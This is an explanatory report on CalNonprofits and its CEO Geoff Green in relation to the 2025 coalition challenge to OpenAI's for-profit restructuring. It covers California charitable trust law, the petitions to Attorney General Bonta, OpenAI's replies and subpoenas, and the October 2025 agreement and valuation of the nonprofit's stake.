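# CalNonprofits, Geoff Green and the challenge to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

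## CalNonprofits, Geoff Green and the law on a charity's assets

The California Association of Nonprofits (CalNonprofits), led by chief executive Geoff Green, is a statewide membership and policy alliance of more than 10,000 nonprofit organizations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and in December 2024 proposed to put its business under a for-profit company. During 2025, a coalition of California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups called EyesOnOpenAI asked the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop the restructuring and move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. Neither CalNonprofits nor Green is listed as a signatory of the coalition's January 2025 letter or its April 2025 petition. CalNonprofits addressed the restructuring under its own name in a public webinar in November 2025, a few weeks after Bonta had agreed, on conditions, not to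 oppose it.

CalNonprofits was founded in 1984. According to its *About Us* page, its members range from volunteer-led projects in rural communities to statewide alliances and agencies with many chapters. It lobbies, trains nonprofit managers, collects data on the sector and runs an insurance brokerage for members. The board listed on its *Our People* page includes people from organizations that give grants and organizations that receive them. The chair, Chet Hewitt, is from the Sierra Health Foundation, and other members lead a homelessness agency, a public radio station and a housing law group.

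Most of CalNonprofits' policy work concerns the terms on which the state deals with charities. In 2025, for example, it sponsored Assembly Bill 1318. To receive state grants and contracts, a nonprofit typically had to hold federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, the provision for charities. If the Trump administration revoked a group's exemption because it disliked the group's mission, the group would also lose its state money. CalNonprofits' *New Law Protects California Nonprofits From Political Targeting* explains that the bill lets either federal or state exemption qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 7, 2025, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California AB 1318*, and it took effect immediately. It was the only one of the four sponsored bills in CalNonprofits' *2025 Legislative Wrap-up* (2025) to become law that year. The wrap-up does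 not mention OpenAI, so the restructuring was not part of CalNonprofits' legislative program. That is weak evidence of what CalNonprofits thought about the restructuring, since the decision lay with the Attorney General and not the Legislature.

Green took the post in January 2024, after working at the Santa Barbara City College Foundation, which raises money for a community college. Noozhawk, a Santa Barbara news site, reports that he had previously been CalNonprofits' board chair and treasurer, and credits him with a key part in setting up the State Assembly's select committee on the nonprofit sector. He mainly argues in public that governments rely on charities without consulting them. He told the Santa Barbara Independent (2023) that nonprofits "are rarely leading the public policy discussions." At a legislative hearing in August 2025, he proposed a state Office of Nonprofit Empowerment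 to give nonprofits a point of contact. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced that a bill to create it, SB 1240, had passed the Legislature in 2026 and gone to the governor.

Green has spoken about charity and profit in general terms. When he joined a national panel on nonprofit independence, he said in CalNonprofits' *CEO Geoff Green Among 23 National Experts Guiding Panel on Nonprofit Independence* that charities' ability to "operate free of profit motives and partisan influence" was more important than ever. He did not mention OpenAI there, and it would be a stretch to read the remark as a comment on the case.

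### Why other charities have a stake

An association of charities might care what form OpenAI takes partly because the restructuring could set a precedent, even for a food bank in Stockton that has no dealings with the company. Orson Aguilar, who heads the advocacy group LatinoProsperity and helps lead the coalition, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that an unaccountable conversion would make the nonprofit form "just a temporary convenience" that founders could use to attract talent and trust before cashing out once the organization became valuable. Charities pay no income tax and ask strangers for money on the understanding that nobody will cash out in this way.

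Very few charities own anything that investors want to buy, so the danger the argument describes lies mostly with future technology start-ups and much less with CalNonprofits' typical member. Meta, an OpenAI competitor with an obvious commercial motive, made much the same case to Bonta in December 2024.

Charities also have a financial interest in the outcome. When California's nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s, regulators made them leave the value of their charitable assets in the charitable sector, and the deals produced several large independent grant makers, including the California Endowment. Blue Cross of California alone gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. A similar outcome for OpenAI would create new funders for the organizations that were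 asking for it. This interest does not make their legal argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the law separately from the people invoking it. In its webinar announcement, *Public Good vs Private Gain*, CalNonprofits said that OpenAI "has strayed from its original charitable purpose."

### What binds a charity's assets

California law begins with a rule about property. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General’s Guide for Charities* warns people who are thinking of starting a charity that its assets are irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. If the founders later change their minds they may dissolve the corporation, but they cannot take anything back, and the assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. (In the guide, "public benefit corporation" is the name of California's ordinary nonprofit form. In Delaware, and throughout the OpenAI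 dispute, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit.)

Lawyers call the duty attached to such assets a charitable trust, and it arises even if no donor asked for it. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the California Supreme Court held that a corporation's declaration of solely charitable purposes is enough to bind everything it owns to those purposes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* describes two consequences that bear on OpenAI. A charity that changes its purposes must still use earlier gifts for the purposes it had when it accepted them. The trust may also cover income that the charity earns, on the reasoning that donors supplied the capital that produced it. Robert Katz argued against so strict a rule in a 2005 law review article, saying that trust law should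 not limit directors' discretion over a charity's mission and unrestricted assets.

OpenAI made the same commitment in its founding certificate, which it filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under Article Third, the corporation's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it will seek to open source that technology (release it for anyone to use) "when applicable." Under Article Fifth, everything the corporation owns is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to other tax-exempt charities or to government for a public purpose.

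A charity may still sell what it owns or own a business. If it sells, it must receive full value, and the proceeds stay in the trust. If it owns a business jointly with outside investors, the difficulty is control, because investors who run the business may use the charity's property for their own benefit. The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites federal cases about health-care charities that formed partnerships with for-profit firms. Those cases depended on whether the charity kept enough control to protect its purpose. Most of the argument about OpenAI is therefore about price and control. The two overlap because the right to control a valuable company is itself worth money and counts among a charity's assets.

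The Attorney General has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets under Section 12598 of the Government Code, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The section lets him recover his legal costs from those he sues, but if a court finds his suit frivolous, it may make him pay the charity's costs. He can also investigate a charity's transactions and, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 12588* (2026), require people to testify under oath and hand over documents.

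OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, so California's Attorney General has authority over it only if California law covers charities incorporated elsewhere. The statutory definition of a charitable corporation, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), includes "any similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State," where "foreign" means from outside California. OpenAI clearly meets this definition. It registered with the Attorney General in August 2017 from an address in Mountain View, and gave January 7, 2016 as the date it first received assets.

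However, the law of a corporation's home state normally governs its internal affairs. Citing *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the coalition argues that Delaware law covers matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but that California has the closer connection to assets OpenAI built up there. OpenAI later accepted the main point when it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its October agreement with him. A recital in the memorandum states that his authority extends to out-of-state nonprofits "such as the NFP," meaning OpenAI's own. The memorandum leaves the directors' duties to Delaware law, and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, conducted her own review.

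### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

The founders deliberately made OpenAI a charity. OpenAI (2025) later wrote to Bonta that they believed a public charity was the best vehicle for ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On the 2017 registration form, OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its 2016 application for tax exemption, as quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI promised to release research regularly and stated that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Under the doctrine above, the nonprofit's early software and models were charitable assets, as were its donations. Backers had pledged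 $1 billion, though it is unclear how much of it OpenAI received.

In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money for computing power and staff. Most employees moved to it, along with the research they had produced, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this arrangement "capped-profit." The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit was entitled to any of the returns on that investment.

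How generous this was to the charity depends on how much money one expects AI to make. OpenAI predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. If so, the nonprofit's claim on the remainder was its most valuable asset. The petitioners thought a hundredfold return was so unlikely that the cap "might be entirely theoretical." But they conceded that the 2019 structure was technically acceptable because the nonprofit's board was in charge.

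The nonprofit's position became harder to assess over the next few years. In 2020 it rewrote its purpose clause, which now gave its aim as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and no longer mentioned open source. Under the charitable trust doctrine, gifts made before the change may carry different obligations from those made after it. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in stages. The terms are not fully public, but the *Petition for Attorney General Action* collects press reports that Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money, then 49 percent up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent in the meantime.

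In November 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A majority of employees threatened to quit, Microsoft also applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. The coalition treats the episode as proof that the nonprofit could no longer protect its assets, but it seems safer to conclude only that the board lacked the means to uphold its decision against people with a large financial interest in reversing it. Nobody disputed its legal power to dismiss Altman. The episode is still awkward for a regulator, since the 2019 structure depended on the board's control being real.

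On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI's reasons were financial. It had lost about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, and investors in its latest funding round could reportedly have their $6.6 billion treated as debt if it did not convert within two years. The Markup observed that OpenAI did not announce a transfer of control, but the plan's wording leaves little doubt that it intended one. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit stood to lose its authority over the company and, it appears, its claim to all returns above the caps, so a fair valuation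 would have to include both. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had estimated in October that control alone was worth at least $30 billion.

Bonta's office was already asking questions before that announcement. Reuters had reported the likely change in September, and Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta on September 30, citing Blue Cross as the key precedent. On December 6, 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, citing the clauses of its founding documents that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked OpenAI to provide by January 8, 2025 its restructuring plan, the value of the assets and how it meant to transfer them out of the nonprofit. When reporters from The Markup later asked whether OpenAI had replied, Bonta's spokesperson declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

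## The 2025 petitions to the Attorney General and OpenAI's reply

Bonta's office had given OpenAI until January 8, 2025 to answer its questions about the restructuring plan. On January 29, the leaders of 27 California foundations and nonprofits wrote to him about the plan. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grant maker, and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity signed first. The letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), asked Bonta to investigate both OpenAI's past conduct and its plan. It also asked him to go to court to stop the restructuring unless the charitable assets were independently valued and placed under governance free of profit-seeking. The letter looks hurried, since its first page has the wrong year and one footnote ends with the placeholder "CITE". It promised a formal complaint, which the coalition filed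 ten weeks later.

That complaint was the 29-page petition of April 9. About 60 organizations signed it, and Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the filing as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The January signatories had been foundations and advocacy groups. Labor groups joined in April, including the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the UFCW Western States Council and United Domestic Workers. The grant makers included the California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation and Omidyar Network, and the nonprofits included United Ways of California and Oakland Privacy. Four of the January signatories, including the Weingart Foundation, are not on the April list, and the reason is not public.

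The *Petition for Attorney General Action* asked Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants and then sue. The petitioners wanted a court to:

- halt the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- require a full account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested or developed;
- value the charitable assets at no less than $97.4 billion, counting the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI as one of them;
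- transfer all of those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI, with strong boards and a record of relevant work.

The transfer was the main aim. Blackwell told Politico, "This isn't about trying to stop the conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," as quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. He wanted the public to keep the assets that had been built up for it.

The $97.4 billion figure came from a February 2025 bid for the nonprofit's assets by investors led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder who was suing the company and owned a competitor, xAI. The coalition used a much larger figure in its publicity, citing "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. But that was the valuation of the whole business, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, other investors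 and employees. The petition's minimum, about a third of that, is more defensible.

### CalNonprofits before the agreement

Neither CalNonprofits nor Geoff Green appears on either published list of signatories. The only Green on the petition is Kyra Green, who ran the Center for Policy Initiatives. Some signatories may well belong to CalNonprofits, but a member's signature does not commit the association, which has more than 10,000 members.

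According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the coalition met Bonta in May, sent him another letter in June and joined more than 100 signatories of an open letter in August. No published copy of the June letter with its signatories has been found, so CalNonprofits could have signed it, but there is no evidence that it did. Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, the head of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality, wrote the commentary that CalMatters published in July. Green did not help write it.

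The earliest known mention of OpenAI by CalNonprofits (2025) is a Bluesky post from October 30, two days after OpenAI completed the restructuring, inviting people to the November webinar. Its posts in the preceding three months were about the state budget, federal funding cuts, its policy conference and membership. All four speakers listed for the webinar (Aguilar, Bracy, Don Howard of the Irvine Foundation and Pete Manzo of United Ways of California) had signed the petition. CalNonprofits therefore gave the coalition a platform after the decision was made, but there is no record that it took part in the campaign to influence that decision. It may have been preoccupied with the federal cuts.

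### The reversal of May 5 and the reply of May 15

On May 5, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, two law firms answered the petition for OpenAI. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains the revised plan. The nonprofit alone would appoint the directors of the new public benefit corporation, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. It would also exchange its existing financial interests for a large shareholding, whose size OpenAI did not specify.

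OpenAI told Bonta that it was "just not true" that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. The petitioners' claim had been true when they wrote, because under the December 2024 plan the PBC was to run and control the business. OpenAI had since changed that plan. Its lawyers' reply is most persuasive on the points that the change had settled, but the older accusations did not depend on the December plan.

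The petitioners argued that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust by failing for years to protect its charitable assets. In their view, Sam Altman's reinstatement in 2023 proved that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled the business that had received the nonprofit's staff and research in 2019. They added that Altman had not told the directors that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. He gave up ownership in March 2024.

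OpenAI replied that, even if a charitable trust covers everything the nonprofit owns, the nonprofit's main asset is now its stake in the for-profit business, and nobody has taken that away. The nonprofit had received the stake in 2019 in return for the assets it transferred, at a fair value set by an independent valuation. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that some of the cases in the petition differed from this one, including a case about fraudulent telemarketers and another in which a charity had allegedly given its property to its members for nothing.

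The distinction is fair, since a charity may sell what it owns. But it makes the 2019 price crucial, and OpenAI gave neither the figure nor the name of the valuer. The petitioners also said OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the Attorney General. OpenAI said it had, and cited a filing of November 30, 2020, about 20 months after it announced the partnership.

Addressing the events of 2023, OpenAI pointed to five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. It called the suggestion that employees had backed Altman for the money "outrageous". The employees' motives are hard to prove either way, but their financial interest is clear, because OpenAI defended giving them a share in the business as necessary for recruitment in the same reply.

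OpenAI did not answer the petitioners' argument about open source, which it had removed from its statement of purpose in 2020, shortly after its partnership with Microsoft began. The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California court held that a charity formed to run a hospital could not use its assets for medical clinics, however desirable the clinics were. They argued that money and software acquired under OpenAI's original purpose likewise had to keep serving that purpose. But the original clause called for open source only "when applicable," which leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. The petitioners also conceded that there are serious arguments against releasing powerful AI openly.

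Federal law bars a charity's earnings from benefiting private parties. The petitioners argued that Microsoft and other investors had become the real beneficiaries of OpenAI, which had grown with the help of tax-exempt donations. They relied on cases in which courts considered who benefited from a charity's work, not just who formally controlled it.

OpenAI answered that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also makes money for others, as long as the charity keeps control. It cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary develops the Firefox browser and has had commercial deals with Google and Yahoo. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Google and Yahoo paid Mozilla for search traffic and neither owned a share of its profits. OpenAI's argument about jurisdiction was stronger. When Bonta's office refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf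 in April 2025, it wrote that questions of federal tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service to decide. The petitioners' tax argument could support a case under state law, but Bonta was unlikely to base one on it.

OpenAI considered the requested remedies moot because it saw no transfer of control to stop or put a price on. It also dismissed Musk's bid as a "sham" by a competitor.

A rival's bid is a poor measure of value, especially when the bidder gains from making the restructuring more expensive. But the nonprofit still needed a valuation even though it was keeping control. It was going to exchange its existing financial interests, including its claim to all returns above the investors' caps, for ordinary shares, and someone had to decide how many shares that claim was worth.

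### The Blue Cross precedent

The coalition's request to move the assets rested mainly on what California had done with health insurers. In January 1993, Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit, transferred most of its managed care business to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from the Attorney General and the Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, Blue Cross gave $3 billion to create the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. When another insurer, Health Net, became a for-profit company, it set up the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025).

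Two of these foundations signed both the January letter and the petition. They knew from their own history that the remedy could work. OpenAI also had advisers with that background. Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, and Daniel Zingale, a former senior vice president there, joined a commission that OpenAI set up in April to advise on its philanthropy.

OpenAI objected to the precedent on two grounds. The first was that its nonprofit was not converting into anything, but Blue Cross also began by moving its business into a subsidiary, much as OpenAI did in 2019. The second was that the health cases relied on a statute covering only nonprofits that run health facilities. According to the San Francisco Foundation letter, however, the Legislature passed that law in 1996 in response to the conversions. Still, OpenAI was right that the state had more power over health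 insurers. The Department of Corporations regulated Blue Cross's business, and no California agency had comparable power over an AI company. Bonta would have had to rely on general charity law, and perhaps to test it in court.

The most important difference is the charity's purpose. An insurer's charitable purpose can survive its sale, because a foundation can spend the proceeds on health. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If achieving that depends on decisions made inside the company that builds AGI, an independent foundation with $100 billion and no say in those decisions could be worse placed to achieve it than a poorer nonprofit that controlled the company.

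### Moving the assets or keeping control

In April 2025, a second group of critics, made up of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings. The letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), opposed any transfer of control over AGI from the charity to a for-profit enterprise. Its supporters included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, according to Value The Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. Fortune contrasted it with the coalition's petition, which mainly sought to ensure that the nonprofit received fair market value for what it gave up.

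The two groups agreed that the December plan was unlawful, but they wanted different outcomes. The coalition was willing to accept the nonprofit giving up control if that control was priced and its value given to other charities. Not for Private Gain argued that control was the safeguard and that no payment could replace it. The coalition considered the nonprofit a poor safeguard and a poor custodian of the money because it had already failed to control the business in 2023.

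This explains why the reversal of May 5 did not satisfy the coalition. The reversal gave the signatories of Not for Private Gain part of what they had asked for, but it did not move the assets. Blackwell said that the announcement did not address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit." Altman, who ran the business, also sat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI answered that a majority of the board was independent. After the announcement, Bonta's office told reporters that it was still in talks with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

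In CalMatters' *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*, Aguilar and Bracy argued that the nonprofit's control would weaken as OpenAI sold stakes to pay for deals, such as its nearly $6.5 billion purchase of the device start-up io. Selling shares would reduce the nonprofit's portion of the profits, but under the May plan it would still appoint every director. Aguilar and Bracy made a stronger point when they asked what would happen if the interests of shareholders and the public conflicted. OpenAI's reply to the petition shows why this matters. Under the 2019 structure, investors had been told that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The directors of a PBC need only balance the mission against shareholders' returns and other interests. The nonprofit could therefore keep appointing the directors while their duty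 to the mission became weaker.

The petitioners had also complained that only large shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. The May plan partly addressed this complaint, since the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. But the right to sue is of little use if the nonprofit's board is reluctant to exercise it.

In April the coalition had wanted all the assets moved. By July, Aguilar and Bracy were asking for assets "unrelated to governance" to be transferred to a new independent charity, and for a truly independent nonprofit board with continuing power to oversee OpenAI. Nonprofit Quarterly describes the plan slightly differently, with the new charity's board doing the monitoring. Either version would have brought the coalition closer to Not for Private Gain, because the coalition no longer proposed to exchange control for money.

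### Subpoenas and the $100 billion stake

OpenAI's reply had linked the petitioners' arguments to those of its competitors. Over the following months, it pursued this suspicion by using its litigation with Musk to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), and they called them overly broad and a form of intimidation. The San Francisco Foundation was one of them. Two others, the Midas Project and Encode, had criticized the restructuring but had not signed the April petition. There is no report that CalNonprofits received a subpoena.

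The subpoenas sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had funded them. The San Francisco Foundation, the Midas Project and Encode denied taking money from Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, disputed OpenAI's account of the purpose, saying the company had also demanded his communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode had helped to draft, The Decoder reported.

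OpenAI had some reason to ask whether the coalition was coordinating with Musk, since the coalition had called the arguments in his lawsuit persuasive and used his bid as its minimum valuation. But people can share an argument without coordinating, and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had first asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's charitable status on January 9, 2024, before Musk sued. Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, then proposed much the same remedy as the coalition later did, which was to dissolve the nonprofit if it no longer served its purpose and give the value of its assets to other charities. Whatever OpenAI was entitled to discover, a demand for donor records is costly for a small nonprofit to answer and may discourage others from speaking up.

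OpenAI's own advisory commission, which included Ross and Zingale, also called for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. OpenAI had still not disclosed how large the nonprofit's shareholding would be.

OpenAI first put a figure on the nonprofit's stake on September 11. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would keep control and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. That exceeded the petition's minimum of $97.4 billion, which had been nearly a third of the company's value in April. But the company had since become more valuable, and $100 billion was only a fifth of the $500 billion valuation that CalNonprofits cited in October. On September 24, the San Francisco Examiner's *Why advocates say OpenAI's $100B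 nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025) reported that advocates and leading foundations had urged Bonta and Jennings to reject the plan.

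## The October 2025 agreement and the response of CalNonprofits and the coalition

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta had conditionally agreed not to object in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. The coalition therefore did not get the lawsuit it had asked for, and the charitable assets stayed with OpenAI's own charity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, accepted the restructuring on October 28 on very similar terms.

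### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the business. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to.

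Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation holds about 26 percent of the ordinary shares, so it could defeat such a vote with the support of shareholders holding about another 8 percent.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests that a PBC's directors would otherwise have to weigh. The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, remains a committee of the Foundation. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The memorandum defines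 the committee's authority partly through a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions count as safety decisions. The power appears to be real, since Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

OpenAI had one year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on the Foundation's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

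OpenAI's promise to stay in California is weaker than it sounds. The company agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties and their ability to advance the mission. The agreement also allows for a move, since the Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to one. The same notice period applies to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. The notice gives the Attorney General time to go to court, but he cannot veto any of these changes.

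The Attorney General did gain ways to monitor the company. Its senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. If the Attorney General hires experts to review a transaction that requires notice, the Foundation pays for them. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

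### Why Bonta did not go to court

Bonta explained his decision in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said his office had investigated both the original and the revised plan and had "secured concessions" under which OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and remain in California.

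OpenAI's reversal in May helps explain the decision. When OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, Bonta lost his clearest ground for a lawsuit. He would have had to argue about the price of the exchange, or about events in 2019 and 2023. The settlement also gave him terms that a court might not have ordered, such as the quarterly meetings. But it could not give the coalition the transfer of assets that a successful lawsuit might have.

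The memorandum contains no finding on the petition's older accusations. It also preserves both parties' rights over any other transaction, apparently including the 2019 transfer to the for-profit partnership.

Bonta agreed not to object on the understanding that the restructuring was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He relied "expressly and solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI for this and everything else. He kept all his rights, and the condition for his agreement fails if OpenAI left out a material fact. These terms protect him if OpenAI misled him, but they are a weak basis for assuring the public that the price was fair.

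Several of the memorandum's opening clauses concern jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's contribution to the state economy, given as more than $1 billion a year. These are irrelevant to whether a charity has received full value. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Orson Aguilar attributed the agreement to the company's tremendous influence. The clauses are consistent with his view, but they do not show that Bonta accepted worse terms in return for jobs.

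### What the $130 billion stake was worth

The Foundation received about 26 percent of a company worth roughly $500 billion, a stake worth about $130 billion. Longterm Wiki records Microsoft's holding as 27 percent, worth $135 billion, which also implies a company value of $500 billion.

The Foundation's stake exceeded the petition's minimum of $97.4 billion by about a third. However, the company's valuation had risen from $300 billion in April to $500 billion. The minimum was 32 percent of the April valuation, and the same percentage of $500 billion would be about $162 billion, or $32 billion more than the Foundation's shares were worth.

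The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that a tax filing obtained by The New York Times valued the warrant at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation's shares had by then risen in value to $140.2 billion. With the warrant included, the Foundation came close to the petition's minimum, even adjusted for the company's growth.

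The agreement's fairness is better judged by what the nonprofit gave up, mainly its claim to all returns above the investors' caps, than by the petition's minimum. Press reports said the nonprofit was entitled to about 2 percent of returns until everyone else reached their caps, and to everything after that. If so, and leaving the warrant aside, the old arrangement would pay the nonprofit more than a 26 percent stake only if total returns exceeded the total of the caps by more than about a third. Below that point the new stake is better, and it is much better if the company is very successful but stays well short of that point. OpenAI has not disclosed the total of the caps, so outsiders cannot say how likely the company was to pass that point.

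The coalition also objected to how the price was set. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. That claim is too strong, or at least incomplete, because the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction. But the announcement includes no valuation and does not state what Moelis concluded, so the public still cannot check the result.

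Even a generous price would not have met the petition's other demands. The petitioners wanted independent charities to hold the assets, but the $130 billion went to a charity that shared almost all its directors with the company. They also wanted a price on the right to direct OpenAI. The memorandum does not set one because the Foundation formally kept that right instead of selling it.

That reasoning is incomplete, since the Foundation kept less control than the nonprofit had before. The mission used to take precedence over profit in every decision, and now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The control the Foundation gave up had some value to investors, and no published figure shows what it received in return.

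### CalNonprofits' webinar

CalNonprofits' only known response to the agreement was a free webinar on November 18, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI completed the restructuring. The webinar, "Public Good vs Private Gain: The Implications of OpenAI's Restructuring Plans," was part of the California Policy Forum series. At least two regional philanthropic organizations publicized it, including the Community Foundation for Monterey County in *Implications of OpenAI’s Restructuring Plans* (2025).

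In its announcement, CalNonprofits described the restructuring as "more than corporate maneuvers" and said that the fair development of AI and the interests of Californians, nonprofits and philanthropy were at stake. The discussion was to cover OpenAI's changes in governance, the investigations by the two Attorneys General and "grassroots calls for accountability." All four speakers (Aguilar, Bracy, Don Howard and Pete Manzo) came from the coalition, and the announcement does not name anyone from OpenAI or from Bonta's office.

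It does not mention the October agreement either. In a longer description on the calendar of a San Diego funders' network, CalNonprofits discusses what could follow "if OpenAI abandons its founding charitable mission," as if the outcome were still open. CalNonprofits may have written this before October 28. It also calls OpenAI the largest nonprofit in the world, worth at least $500 billion, but that was the value of the whole company, of which the nonprofit owned about a quarter.

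Geoff Green is not among the speakers, and he is not known to have made any public statement about the outcome. The event page has no link to a recording, and no transcript has been found. The announcement is therefore the best evidence of CalNonprofits' position. It shows that CalNonprofits agreed with the coalition that OpenAI had strayed from its purpose, but not whether CalNonprofits thought the agreement inadequate or wanted Bonta to sue.

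### The coalition's objections

Aguilar, Howard and Bracy gave their views of the outcome to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026. They spoke for their organizations and the coalition, not for CalNonprofits.

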